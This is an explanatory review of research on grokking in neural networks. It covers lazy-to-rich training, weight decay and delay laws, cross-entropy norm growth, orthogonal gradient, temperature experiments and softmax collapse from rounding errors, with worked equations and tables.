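A network's features are the quantities it computes internally from the input and combines into an output. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, argue that grokking happens when a network first fits its data with nearly unchanged random features and only later learns better ones. In the early, "lazy" regime, the weights w stay so close to their starting values w₀ that a linear approximation describes the output:

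f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀)

In the "lazy" regime, training is ordinary linear regression, with the gradient ∇f(w₀, x) at the initial weights w₀ acting as a fixed set of features. The network can fit the training examples this way, but it generalizes badly if those features don't suit the task. In the "rich" regime, the features change during training.

Kumar and colleagues control laziness by multiplying the network's output by a constant α. When α is large, the network can fit the data with tiny changes to its weights, and its features barely change. Using large initial weights or dividing the targets by α has the same effect. With squared error, rescaling the targets changes the training objective, so the objective helps determine whether a network starts out lazy.

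Their main evidence against explanations based on a falling weight norm is a two-layer network that grokked while its weight norm was rising. It was trained on addition modulo 23 with squared error and no weight decay. They also varied α in the one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied, which uses cross-entropy and weight decay. The delay shrank continuously until it vanished at α = 0.15. On images of handwritten digits, they removed the delay in the same way without changing the initial weights.

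Lazy training alone is not enough to cause this delay. The initial features must also suit the task badly, and there must be enough data to learn better ones but not so much that fitting the training data already amounts to learning the rule. In one experiment, worse initial features led to a longer delay but a better final result, because the network had to learn new ones. *Position* (2025) attributes grokking to a poor starting point and recommends starting in the rich regime, by scaling down the initial weights or outputs or scaling up the targets.

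Lyu and colleagues proved that the change of regime is sharp for a broad class of networks with large initial weights and small weight decay. Suppose the initial weights are α times some fixed size. During the early phase, weight decay shrinks them to α · exp(−λt), while their direction hardly changes. (Time t here is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate.) As long as this factor is large, small changes in direction are enough to fit the data. The factor reaches 1 at

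t = (ln α)/λ

With α = 100 and λ = 0.001, this happens at t ≈ 4,600. For any small fraction c, if α is large enough, the network still behaves like the lazy solution at (1 − c) times this value but no longer does at (1 + c) times this value. The transition therefore becomes short relative to the delay, though it may still take many steps.

In Lyu and colleagues' experiments on addition modulo 97, stronger weight decay made the transition happen earlier, until the decay was so strong that training accuracy collapsed. Without weight decay, the network still eventually reached perfect test accuracy, but the transition was no longer sharp. In this case, removing a term from the objective made the rise more gradual but also delayed it. They also constructed a task on which only the early, lazy solution generalizes. Test accuracy on that task was perfect at first and then suddenly dropped, which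 they call "misgrokking".

The explanations based on norm and on features are compatible if weight decay ends the lazy regime. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) gives a formal version in which training quickly converges to the lazy solution, then slowly drifts towards solutions with a smaller norm that still fit the data. In modular addition, the network uses a memorizing circuit before this drift and a generalizing circuit after it. The explanations still conflict in cases without weight decay or with a rising norm. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) concludes that weight norm and grokking often go together but that the causal relationship is still unclear.

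### The delay in ridge regression

Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, proved for one model that training error falls early, test error stays high long afterwards, and test error eventually becomes small. The model is ridge regression, which means linear regression with a penalty on squared weights. It has no circuits, and its features never change. With m weights θ, n training examples and fixed features φ(x), the objective is

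(1/2n) Σᵢ (θ·φ(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + (λ/2)‖θ‖²

The network has more weights than training examples, so some combinations of weights don't affect any training prediction. In the standard set-up of Xu and colleagues, 100 examples constrain at most 100 directions in a space of 1,000 weights. The remaining 900 or more directions start with random values, which still affect predictions on new inputs.

The calculation is simplest if the right answer is always zero, so that every weight should shrink to zero. Let s measure how strongly the training data vary along a direction that they do constrain. One step of gradient descent multiplies the weight component along that direction by 1 − η(s + λ). A component that the data cannot see shrinks only through weight decay, by a factor of 1 − ηλ. With η = 0.1 and s = 1:

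| | λ = 0.001 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Seen component, factor per step | 0.8999 | 0.89 |
| Steps to shrink it a hundredfold | 44 | 40 |
| Unseen component, factor per step | 0.9999 | 0.99 |
| Steps to shrink it a hundredfold | 46,000 | 460 |

The training error depends only on the seen components and is nearly zero after a few dozen steps, while the test error also depends on the unseen ones. Raising λ a hundredfold hardly affects how fast the model fits its training data but makes it generalize about a hundred times sooner.

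In this model, once the seen components are gone, the squared test error falls by the same small percentage at every step, halving about every 3,500 steps at λ = 0.001. This steady decline looks sudden on the usual logarithmic time axis.

Scoring predictions against a threshold adds to the effect. Suppose that predictions start out normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and that a prediction counts as right if it is within 0.01 of zero. At λ = 0.001, training accuracy passes 90% around step 48. Test accuracy passes 10% around step 25,000 and 90% around step 51,000. This climb takes about 26,000 steps, but it looks steep on a logarithmic axis because the step count only doubles. At λ = 0.1, the same climb runs from about step 250 to step 510. Stronger weight decay shortens the delay and the climb in the same proportion, so the ability arrives sooner but there are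 far fewer steps in which to notice it coming.

Weight decay has no cost here because zero is the right answer. If the right value of a seen component is θ*, weight decay pulls the component away from it, and the two forces balance at

θ = θ* · s/(s + λ)

With s = 1, the component ends up at 99.9% of its right value for λ = 0.001 but at only 91% for λ = 0.1. In a direction where the data vary less, with s = 0.1, the figures fall to 99% and 50%. The general theorem of Xu and colleagues therefore limits weight decay to at most the order of ε/‖θ*‖², where ε is the acceptable error. Halving ε roughly halves the permitted decay, which doubles their lower bound on the time to generalize. The theorem also requires the number of examples to grow as 1/ε², because weight decay sets unseen components to zero even if their right value is not zero.

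The length of the wait depends much less on the initial weights than on the decay. Making the initial weights ten times larger adds a fixed number of steps, about 23,000 in the example with λ = 0.001, whereas making the decay ten times weaker multiplies the wait by ten. Xu and colleagues found the same pattern in ridge regression experiments and, less exactly, in two-layer neural networks trained to output zero. They conclude that grokking results from particular training settings and that avoiding it does not require a new architecture or algorithm. The proof does not cover noisy labels or networks that learn their features.

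### How far stronger weight decay helps

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, propose a similar formula for transformers:

delay ∝ (1/γ) · ln(‖θ_mem‖²/‖θ_post‖²)

θ_mem and θ_post are the weights after memorizing and after generalizing, and γ is the rate at which the optimizer shrinks the weights. In gradient descent γ equals ηλ, and in the AdamW runs it was about 1.41 times that. The squared norm after memorizing was 7.5 to 28.5 times the squared norm after generalizing. The predicted delay depends on the logarithm of this ratio, so it is only two-thirds longer at the top of the range than at the bottom.

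Across 293 runs, the delay was close to inversely proportional to both weight decay and the learning rate. The formula also covers a case without grokking, sparse parity, a task in which the answer depends on a few of many binary inputs. There the norm was larger at the end than after memorization, and none of 15 runs had a delay. Truong and colleagues also used the formula to predict the delay as soon as a network had memorized its training data, with an average error of 34.6% over 60 seeds. Any such prediction requires a value for the norm after generalization, before the network has generalized. The derivation also assumes that the network is nearly linear in its weights, and its formal condition for this requires a much wider network than the one they trained. They defend the assumption on the grounds that the norm closely followed an exponential decline.

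Manir and Rupa's weight-decay sweeps provide an independent check on whether the delay is inversely proportional to weight decay. If it is, multiplying the two should always give the same number.

| Network and optimizer | Weight decay | Runs that generalized | Average delay, steps | Decay × delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward, gradient descent with momentum | 0.00001 | 0 of 3 | | |
| | 0.00005 | 1 of 3 | 388,000 | 19 |
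| | 0.0001 | 3 of 3 | 220,000 | 22 |
| | 0.0005 | 3 of 3 | 45,333 | 23 |
| | 0.001 | 3 of 3 | 25,333 | 25 |
| | 0.002 | 0 of 3 | | |
| Transformer, AdamW | 0.01 | 0 of 3 | | |
| | 0.1 | 3 of 3 | 202,667 | 20,000 |
| | 0.5 | 3 of 3 | 35,333 | 18,000 |
| | 1 | 3 of 3 | 44,000 | 44,000 |
| | 2 | 3 of 3 | 65,333 | 131,000 |
| | 5 | 3 of 3 | 24,000 | 120,000 |

The feed-forward network follows the law well. The transformer follows it up to a weight decay of 0.5, but a further tenfold increase barely shortens the delay. With three seeds per setting, the individual averages are unreliable, but chance is unlikely to explain a sevenfold change in the product. Once weight decay is strong enough, something other than the shrinking of the weights seems to limit how fast the transformer generalizes.

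Manir and Rupa describe the feed-forward network's workable range as narrow, with failure on both sides. At 0.00001, the network memorized its examples but had not generalized after 400,000 steps. This is consistent with the law, which predicts a delay of over two million steps. At 0.002, the network could not even fit the training data. Only the upper limit is a real barrier, and it lies right next to the setting with the shortest delay. The transformer worked across at least a fiftyfold range.

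This upper limit can distort comparisons between networks. Manir and Rupa report that none of five runs with four layers generalized, while four of five runs with two layers did. They attribute the failure to depth, but those runs used a weight decay of 0.002. With a decay of 0.0005, double the width and a larger learning rate, all five runs of a four-layer network generalized, after 45,600 steps on average. The effect of the activation function also depended on these settings. Under the first settings, GELU failed in every run and ReLU generalized in two of five. Under the second, ReLU generalized in all five runs and GELU was the fastest.

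### Grokking without weight decay

In ridge regression, the model generalizes only after weight decay has shrunk the part of its weights that the training data doesn't constrain. Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, analyse a classifier that generalizes late for a different reason. Each input contains a weak but perfectly reliable signal, equal to ε for one class and −ε for the other, and d random numbers unrelated to the class. The output is u · v · signal plus a weighted sum of the random numbers, and training minimizes squared error, with or without a penalty on the weights.

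With n = 400 examples and d = 360, the random numbers can account for about 90% of the variation in the training labels by coincidence, and the classifier learns to exploit this almost immediately. The contribution of the signal, θ = εuv, grows much more slowly, because its growth is proportional to the signal's strength, to its own current size, and to the small share of the labels that the random numbers leave unexplained:

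dθ/dt ≈ 2ερ · θ(1 − θ − β), with ρ = 1 − d/n and β = λ/(ερ)

With ε = 0.01, no weight decay and a starting value of θ = 0.001, the network classifies 95% of new inputs correctly once θ reaches about 0.83, at t ≈ 4,250. Simulations with these values of n, d and ε matched the predicted times.

Weight decay makes the wait longer here. At λ = 0.0001, the classifier reaches 95% accuracy at t ≈ 5,170, and above λ ≈ 0.00017 it never does, because the penalty keeps θ below the required value. There are more examples than random numbers, so the data are enough to correct every misleading weight without weight decay, and the penalty mainly limits the useful weight. If there were more random numbers than examples, the random numbers would fit the labels completely, and the classifier would not generalize.

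In the formula, a better starting point also makes the ability appear earlier without making its rise more gradual. Starting from θ = 0.01 instead of 0.001, the classifier reaches 95% accuracy at t ≈ 3,100 instead of 4,250. But the climb from 55% to 95%, which is 10% to 90% of the way from guessing to perfect accuracy, takes about 1,290 units of time in both cases.

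## What does cross-entropy do once every training answer is right?

Ridge regression and Gning and Dohmatob's classifier both minimize squared error, which reaches its lowest value at finite weights. Many grokking experiments use cross-entropy instead, and cross-entropy has no such minimum once the network classifies every training example correctly. Multiplying all the logits by the same number c > 1 keeps them in the same order, so no prediction changes, but it still lowers the loss. If y is the right answer, the loss at scale c is

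loss(c) = ln(1 + Σₖ≠y exp(−c · (z_y − zₖ)))

When the right answer has the highest logit, every gap z_y − zₖ is positive, and every term in the sum shrinks as c grows. The loss approaches zero without ever reaching it. With three possible answers, logits of 2, 1 and 0, and the first answer right:

| Multiplier c | Logits | Probability of the right answer | Cross-entropy | Squared error on the logits |
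|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8, 0.4, 0 | 0.472 | 0.751 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 2, 1, 0 | 0.665 | 0.408 | 2 |
| 2 | 4, 2, 0 | 0.867 | 0.143 | 13 |
| 5 | 10, 5, 0 | 0.993 | 0.0068 | 106 |
| 10 | 20, 10, 0 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 | 461 |

Squared error on the logits, with targets of 1, 0 and 0, is lowest when the logits are multiplied by c = 0.4, and it climbs steeply as c increases further. Squared error on the softmax probabilities would keep falling, as cross-entropy does. Scaling up the logits lowers cross-entropy only where the model's answer is right. If the third answer were correct, doubling the logits would raise the loss from 2.41 to 4.14.

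Once every training answer is right, enlarging all the logits still lowers the cross-entropy loss without changing any prediction. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) call this naive loss minimization and argue that it causes the delay in grokking.

### Growing weights and widening margins

Larger weights produce larger logits. In feed-forward networks with ReLU activations and no constant terms, the logits grow as a fixed power of the weights, and that power is the number of layers, D. Such networks are called homogeneous. Lengthening the weight vector θ by a small fraction α gives

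f((1 + α)θ; x) = (1 + α)ᴰ · f(θ; x)

With three layers, weights that are 1% larger make the logits 3% larger. The direction of θ itself is therefore a direction of naive loss minimization. Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions, θ · ∇zₖ = D · zₖ, shows how steeply the loss falls that way. Combining it with the slope of cross-entropy for each logit, which is the predicted probability minus the truth, gives

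θ · ∇loss = −D · (z_y − Σₖ pₖzₖ)

The expression in brackets is the right answer's logit minus the probability-weighted average of all the logits. It is positive whenever the right answer has the highest logit. If the right answer's logit is 2 and the others are 1 and 0, the expression equals 0.42, so making the weights of a two-layer network 1% larger lowers the loss by about 0.0085.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out where this growth leads in a linear classifier without regularization, on data that a flat boundary can separate. After t steps of gradient descent, the weights are roughly

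w(t) ≈ ŵ · ln t

Here the direction of ŵ gives the maximum-margin boundary, the one as far as possible from the nearest training examples. The loss falls as 1/t, but for almost all datasets the error in the weights' direction falls only as 1/ln t. Between step 1,000 and step 1,000,000, the loss drops about a thousandfold while the error in direction halves. Predictions can therefore keep improving long after the training loss is close to zero.

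Soudry and colleagues saw something similar in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Between the 50th and the 4,000th pass through the data, the norm of the last layer rose from 13.6 to 27.5 and the training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003. The error rate on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but the loss on those images rose from 0.52 to 1.18, because larger logits made the network more confident in its remaining mistakes. Anyone tracking only the held-out loss would have thought the network was getting worse. Accuracy improved slowly, and mostly within the first 400 passes, so this is not a case of grokking.

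Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended the theory to deep networks. They divided the margin by ‖θ‖ᴰ, so that enlarging the weights θ cannot inflate it, and proved that once the training loss is low enough, a smoothed version of this normalized margin never decreases. The weight norm grows without limit, in proportion to (ln t)^(1/D). Their proof splits each update into a part along θ, which only lengthens θ, and a part at right angles to θ, which changes its direction. Only the second part improves the normalized margin. They also found that the margin improved much faster when they raised the learning rate as the loss fell, which suggests that part of the slowness comes from shrinking gradients.

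The loss function affects which boundary a linear classifier converges to, as well as how fast it gets there. In *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018) studied how convergence depends on the loss function's tail, meaning how quickly the loss approaches zero as the margin grows. Linear classifiers still reach the maximum-margin boundary under many losses, but not under those with a heavy enough tail.

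Norm growth is also common in language models, but it may have a different cause there. *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training* (Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues, 2020) examined 104 snapshots from the training of T5-base, a Google language model with 220 million weights, and found that the norm grew in proportion to the square root of the number of training steps. The paper also proved that transformers without constant terms are approximately homogeneous, so naive loss minimization is possible in principle. But in T5-base, the cosine similarity between the updates and the weights (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles) rose to only about 0.15 and then decayed toward 0.

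Updates at right angles to the weights still increase their norm, but more slowly than updates that point in the same direction as the weights. Starting from zero, 100 steps of length 1 produce a norm of 100 if they all point the same way and a norm of 10 if each is at right angles to the sum of the earlier ones. The growth of T5's norm matches the second pattern. One likely reason is that T5 never gets every training answer right, since most text has several plausible continuations, and scaling up the logits raises the loss wherever the model is wrong.

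### Removing the part of the update that only scales

Prieto and colleagues measured this alignment in the small networks that grok. They trained a feed-forward network with two hidden layers and a one-layer transformer on arithmetic modulo 113, without weight decay. Soon after the networks fit their training data, the updates lined up with the direction of naive loss minimization, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.9 in the output layers. The alignment was weaker in earlier layers. Feed-forward networks with constant terms, which are not exactly homogeneous, showed about as much alignment as those without. Even at a similarity of 0.9, the part of the update at right angles to that direction has 44% of the update's full length, so useful learning continues alongside the scaling.

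Their remedy, which they call ⊥Grad or orthogonal gradient, removes the scaling part of the gradient g at every step:

g⊥ = g − (θ·g / θ·θ) · θ

θ ← θ − η · g⊥

Suppose the weights are 3 and 4 and the gradient is (−2, −1). Then θ·g = −10 and θ·θ = 25, so the method adds 0.4 · (3, 4) to the gradient and gets (−0.8, 0.6). With a learning rate of 0.1, an ordinary step would increase the norm from 5 to 5.20, while the projected step leaves it at 5.00. Prieto and colleagues proved that a small enough projected step always lowers the loss, unless the projected gradient is zero. In this example, the projected step lowers the loss only a fifth as fast as an ordinary step, because most of the ordinary step's improvement would have come from scaling up the weights.

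With this change, a transformer trained on subtraction modulo 113 reached 100% test accuracy within 400 iterations, without first overfitting and without weight decay. A feed-forward network trained on modular addition also generalized sooner with orthogonal gradient than with the best of several weight-decay settings. Increasing weight decay shortened the delay before generalization up to a point, but a value of 8 prevented the network from generalizing fully.

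This is good evidence that the delay is not inherent to the task or the network, but orthogonal gradient changes the update rule and leaves the training objective unchanged. The input format also affects the delay. Grokking experiments usually give each number its own input unit, which makes pairs easy to memorize. When Prieto and colleagues instead represented each number by a random 14-bit string, training and test accuracy rose together without regularization.

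Orthogonal gradient did little for more ordinary tasks. It raised accuracy on CIFAR-100, a 100-category set of photographs, from 60.0% to 62.7%, but lowered it on the larger ImageNet set from 69.3% to 69.0%. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, it reduced how often the correct word in Wikipedia text was among the model's top five predictions, from 60.5% to 59.6%. None of these experiments tested whether abilities appeared more gradually.

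### Why weight decay helps only after a delay

Weight decay scales down the weights that naive loss minimization scales up. The weights still grow at first, because a larger norm lowers the cross-entropy by more than it raises the penalty. For example, if the two-layer network with logits of 2, 1 and 0 has a weight norm of 5 and λ is 0.01, making the weights 1% larger lowers the cross-entropy by 0.0085 and raises the penalty, (λ/2)‖θ‖², by only 0.0025. The weights keep growing until the two effects balance, at a norm of about 7.4 and logits of about 4.3, 2.2 and 0. After that, only a change in the weights' direction can lower the total loss.

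Prieto and colleagues found that the cross-entropy first fell during training while the penalty rose, and that later both fell. The second phase is the slow drift toward smaller weights that the weight-decay theories describe. Musat (2025), in *The Geometry of Grokking*, also derives this drift for very small learning rates and weight decay. Orthogonal gradient skips the first phase because it prevents the scaling from starting.

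### Holding the norm fixed

If growing weights cause the delay, holding the norm at a chosen value should control it. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, did this in a feed-forward network trained on addition modulo 59. They first let the network train freely and recorded its norm when test accuracy reached 90%. In new runs, they multiplied all the weights by a common factor after every step, starting after memorization, to hold the norm at a fixed multiple ρ of that value. The median times to reach 90% test accuracy, over 16 seeds, were:

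| Held norm, relative to free training | Steps to 90% test accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 |
| 1.00 | 4,077 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 |
| 1.30 | 27,925 |

The slowest setting took 19 times as long as the fastest. By comparison, an eightfold increase in the learning rate shortened the wait by a factor of between 1.7 and 3.2. A finer sweep up to ρ = 1.25 fitted an exponential:

T ∝ exp(7.6 · ρ)

Each increase of 0.1 in ρ roughly doubles the wait before the network generalizes. Almost every run generalized, whatever norm it was held at, so the norm didn't have to cross a threshold first. Freely trained networks generalize at similar norms probably only because of how far weight decay has shrunk the weights by then. The exponential law is compatible with the logarithmic delay law that Truong and colleagues derived earlier, which applies when weight decay is free to shrink the norm. Rescaling the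 weights once and then letting the norm recover changed the wait by at most about 15%.

The results at the top of the range are less reliable. At ρ = 1.25, the network generalized after about 25,400 steps in standard precision, but when the same group later repeated the run with more precise arithmetic, it had not generalized after 60,000. Rounding errors evidently caused the early transition, and they may also explain why the wait at ρ = 1.30 falls below the exponential curve. Up to ρ = 1.15, the two precisions agree, and the effect is ninefold.

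These results suggest that orthogonal gradient also works because it keeps the weights near their small initial norm, and a network held at a low norm generalizes early. Preventing growth alone is not enough, since the network held at ρ = 1.00 still took about 4,000 steps to generalize.

### Weights or logits?

A larger norm also means larger logits, so these experiments cannot tell which of the two lengthens the delay. Truong (2026), in *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?*, separated them by dividing the logits by a constant, the temperature τ, before computing the loss:

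loss = −ln softmax(z/τ)_y

A higher temperature lowers the logit scale, the overall size of the logits that the loss sees, while the norm stays fixed. Since τ is part of the loss, this is also an unusually clean test of the training objective, with the same network, data and optimizer throughout. Truong measured the logit scale as the average length of the vector z/τ at the time of generalization. For addition modulo 59, with 12 seeds per setting:

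| Held norm | Temperature | Steps to 90% test accuracy | Logit scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.0 | 3,675 | 23.9 |
| 1.15 | 1.0 | 12,600 | 34.3 |
| 1.15 | 1.15 | 9,100 | 29.5 |
| 1.15 | 1.3 | 6,825 | 26.5 |
| 1.15 | 1.5 | 4,700 | 23.1 |
| 1.15 | 1.7 | 3,450 | 20.9 |

Raising the norm by 15% made the wait 3.4 times as long, and raising the temperature removed the extra wait. By interpolation, the larger-norm network would need about 5,200 steps at the original logit scale of 23.9, so restoring that scale removes 83% of the extra wait, and 89% in the same experiment modulo 97. Memorization took 175 to 250 steps at every temperature, so raising the temperature did not simply speed up all learning.

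Truong then combined four norms with three temperatures. Across the 12 combinations, the logit scale alone explained 97% of the variance in the logarithm of the time to generalize, and adding the norm explained only 1–2 percentage points more. For example, a norm of 1.05 with a temperature of 1.3 and a norm of 1.15 with a temperature of 1.7 both gave a logit scale of 20.9, and the networks generalized after 3,050 and 3,450 steps. Even at the ordinary norm, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.7 cut the time from 3,675 steps to 1,700.

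Two other results from the same paper fit less well. When Truong kept the total norm constant but moved some of it from the input layer to the output layer, the time to generalize fell from 3,962 to 1,825 steps, although the logit scale barely changed. Three of the 12 seeds didn't generalize in time at that setting. In a transformer, holding the norm 15% higher increased the time from 1,238 to 16,112 steps, but the logit scale fell from 208 to 165. A higher temperature still shortened the delay by a factor of 4.7. Truong considers the logit scale a noisy measure in the transformer and reports no recovery fraction for it. Temperature clearly matters in both networks, but the measured logit scale accounts for its effect only in the feed-forward one.

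Why large logits slow generalization is also uncertain. Truong attributes the effect to saturation of the softmax, whose probabilities get so close to 0 and 1 that the gradient almost vanishes. But AdamW, the optimizer in these experiments, largely cancels a uniform change in gradient size, though not a change in the relative influence of different examples. On a confident right answer, the gradient shrinks roughly exponentially with the logit margin, defined here as the right answer's logit minus the log-sum-exp of the wrong ones (the logarithm of their summed exponentials). Lyu and Li subtract only the highest wrong logit, which gives nearly the same number when one wrong answer is well ahead of the others. An example with a margin of 2 has about seven times the influence of one with a margin of 4. If the logits double, the ratio rises to about 50, and a few examples dominate each update.

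Lazy training is another possible explanation. Dividing the logits by 1.7 is the same as multiplying the network's output by 0.59, and Kumar and colleagues had already shortened and then eliminated the delay in a transformer by reducing that multiplier. They interpreted the change as an earlier start to feature learning. Truong's experiment, unlike theirs, fixes the norm, but it doesn't show whether saturation or lazy training is responsible.

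A higher temperature may also have less effect in an ordinary run, where the weights can grow to offset it. Prieto and colleagues divided the logits by 100,000 in a network without weight decay, but this only delayed the rounding errors that zero out gradients and stop learning.

### Squared error has a different route

Truong repeated the experiment with squared error on the logits. Because the targets determine how large the logits should be, the logit scale stayed near its baseline, varying by only about 10% across the temperatures. Raising the norm by 15% still multiplied the time to generalize by 1.9 on the modulo-59 task and 1.7 on the modulo-97 task, compared with 3.4 under cross-entropy. The norm therefore affects the time to generalize under squared error independently of the logit scale.

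The temperature was not inert, however. At 1.7, it removed about 60% of the time that the larger norm had added. Truong leaves this unexplained, partly because modulo 97 much of the change was in memorization. The algebra suggests a reason:

(z/τ − y)² = (z − τy)² / τ²

Under squared error, a temperature of 1.7 is equivalent to raising the target for the right answer from 1 to 1.7 and dividing the loss by a constant. AdamW largely cancels the effect of that division. Larger targets should make training less lazy, which should shorten the delay if the lazy-training explanation is right.

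At the baseline settings, networks trained with squared error had much shorter delays than those trained with cross-entropy. The delay was 925 steps instead of 3,500 on the modulo-59 task, and 250 instead of 1,575 on the modulo-97 task. The loss was not the only difference, because the clamp on the norm began at step 50 under squared error and at step 500 under cross-entropy. Prieto and colleagues also found that squared error does not always lead to generalization. Without regularization, networks with more than one hidden layer did not generalize under squared error in settings where shallower ones did.

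Nor does a finite minimum guarantee that the delay disappears. Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization*, add a penalty on the logits to cross-entropy in a linear classifier with two classes:

loss = (1 − α) · ln(1 + e⁻ᶻ) + α · z²

Here z is the logit, signed so that positive values are correct. The loss is lowest at z ≈ 1.1 with α = 0.1 and at z ≈ 2.8 with α = 0.01, so training moves the logits toward a fixed value instead of increasing them indefinitely. On data with a perfectly reliable signal and many irrelevant inputs, the penalty halved the data the classifier needed to generalize, from two training examples per input dimension to one. Between those two amounts, adding the penalty to the objective made generalization possible, but when the penalty was weak, the classifier generalized only after a delay, which is known as grokking.

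### How far the results reach

The choice of loss can control much of the delay in small feed-forward networks that do modular arithmetic. It is less clear how far the results apply to other networks and tasks, and most of the quantitative evidence on norm and temperature comes from one research group. On sparse parity, holding the norm high had the same effect as weaker weight decay, so the norm had no separate effect.

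Layer normalization, which most language models use, is a larger obstacle. It rescales a network's internal signals to a standard size, so enlarging the weights in front of it has little or no effect on the logits. In a transformer with layer normalization, Truong, Doan and colleagues found that holding any one group of weights at a higher norm at most about doubled the delay. Without layer normalization, the exponential law returned and was about twice as steep as in the feed-forward network. The output layer's weights can still enlarge the logits because they come after the last normalization. However, no one has repeated the temperature experiment in a large language model.

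None of these experiments measured rise width. Truong recorded when each network first reached 90% test accuracy, but not how long it took to rise there from 10%. In ridge regression, stronger weight decay shortened the delay and the rise in the same proportion. If temperature works the same way, the setting that cut the delay from 12,600 to 3,450 steps also shortened the rise by a factor of about 3.7. With orthogonal gradient, the network reached full test accuracy within 400 iterations, so the rise took at most 400. Test accuracy no longer lagged far behind training accuracy, but the ability still appeared quickly.

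## How can rounding errors stop learning or make it jump?

Once every training answer is right, cross-entropy keeps falling as the logits grow. In theory they can grow forever, but on a real computer they eventually exceed the precision of the arithmetic. Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, as a limited number of significant binary digits and an exponent that sets the scale. The common 32-bit format has 24 significant bits. It can represent numbers as small as 10⁻³⁸, but the values just above 1 are about 10⁻⁷ apart, so adding 0.00000003 to 1 gives exactly 1. Prieto and colleagues call this an absorption error and found that it can stop a network's learning.

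### From absorption to a zero gradient

*A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) gives the example of a network with logits of 9, −9 and −9, where the first answer is right. Standard software first subtracts the largest logit from each one, because the exponential of a large logit could exceed the largest number the format can hold. The shifted logits are 0, −18 and −18, and their exponentials are 1, 0.000000015 and 0.000000015. These should add up to 1.00000003, but 32-bit arithmetic rounds the sum to exactly 1. The right answer then gets a probability of exactly 1, a loss of −ln 1 = 0, and a gradient (its probability minus 1) of 0. The wrong answers' gradients equal their probabilities and are stored accurately, because the numbers the format can represent are spaced much more closely near 0.

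| | Exact value | 32-bit result |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 3.05 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 |
| Gradient, right answer | −3.05 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 |
| Gradient, each wrong answer | 1.52 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.52 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Sum of the three gradients | 0 | 3.05 × 10⁻⁸ |

Without rounding errors, the gradients with respect to the logits add up to zero, so the upward push on the right logit equals the total downward push on the wrong ones. In softmax collapse, rounding removes the upward push and leaves only the downward push on the wrong logits.

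Whether an example collapses depends on its logit margin m, the right answer's logit minus the log-sum-exp of the wrong ones. In the example, m is 9 − (−9 + ln 2), or about 17.3. The sum of the shifted exponentials is 1 + e⁻ᵐ. As Maaz (2026), in *Property-Based Testing for Robust Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, shows, a format with b significant bits rounds this sum to 1 when e⁻ᵐ is smaller than 2⁻ᵇ, which means

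m > b · ln 2

| Format | Significant bits | Largest margin before collapse | Probability left for the wrong answers at that margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit (bf16) | 8 | 5.5 | 1 in 256 |
| 32-bit | 24 | 16.6 | 1 in 17 million |
| 64-bit | 53 | 36.7 | 1 in 9 × 10¹⁵ |

If software computes the loss in bf16, the gradient for the right answer rounds to zero once the network is about 99.6% confident. In 64-bit arithmetic, few networks become confident enough for this to happen.

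### Collapse can end generalization

Prieto and colleagues trained a feed-forward network on addition modulo 113 without regularization and measured the share of training examples that had collapsed at every pass through the data. Test accuracy stopped improving when collapse began. Computing the softmax in 64-bit arithmetic delayed collapse and let test accuracy climb further, while 16-bit arithmetic made collapse start earlier. Smaller training sets also made it start earlier, because they are easier to fit. When the network trained on 40% of the addition table, collapse began before it had made any progress on unseen sums, even in 64-bit arithmetic. So when a network fails to grok without weight decay, rounding may have stopped its training.

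To test whether collapse stops generalization, they took a network that was generalizing and, from the 6,000th pass on, multiplied the right answer's logit by zero so that it received no gradient. Generalization stopped, much as it does after a real collapse. This intervention is somewhat cruder than collapse because it also changes the wrong answers' gradients. Collapse also stopped generalization under gradient descent with a learning rate that compensates for shrinking gradients, so the effect does not depend on an optimizer like AdamW.

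Rounding can also contribute to a delay that ends in a jump. In another experiment, Prieto and colleagues trained a network on 200 images of handwritten digits, with initial weights 100 times the usual size. The logits were so large that nearly all examples collapsed early in training. Without weight decay, the network stayed stuck. With weight decay, the weights shrank until examples began to come out of collapse, and test accuracy then rose. Weight decay therefore helped by reducing rounding errors, in addition to any effect it had in favoring simpler solutions.

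Their remedy, StableMax, replaces the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows much more slowly:

s(x) = x + 1 if x ≥ 0, and 1/(1 − x) if x < 0

pₖ = s(zₖ) / Σⱼ s(zⱼ)

For logits of 9, −9 and −9, s gives 10, 0.1 and 0.1, so the right answer has a probability of 98% and still receives a substantial gradient. For logits of L, −L and −L in 32-bit arithmetic, ordinary softmax collapses once L passes about 8.7, whereas StableMax doesn't collapse until L reaches several thousand.

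With this change, feed-forward networks grokked on three standard tasks without any regularization, in settings where they had stayed at chance with ordinary cross-entropy. Their weight norms rose substantially as they generalized, as in Kumar and colleagues' experiment with squared error. On modular addition, the output weights had a periodic structure similar to the one weight decay produces. But StableMax did not remove the delay between fitting the training data and generalizing.

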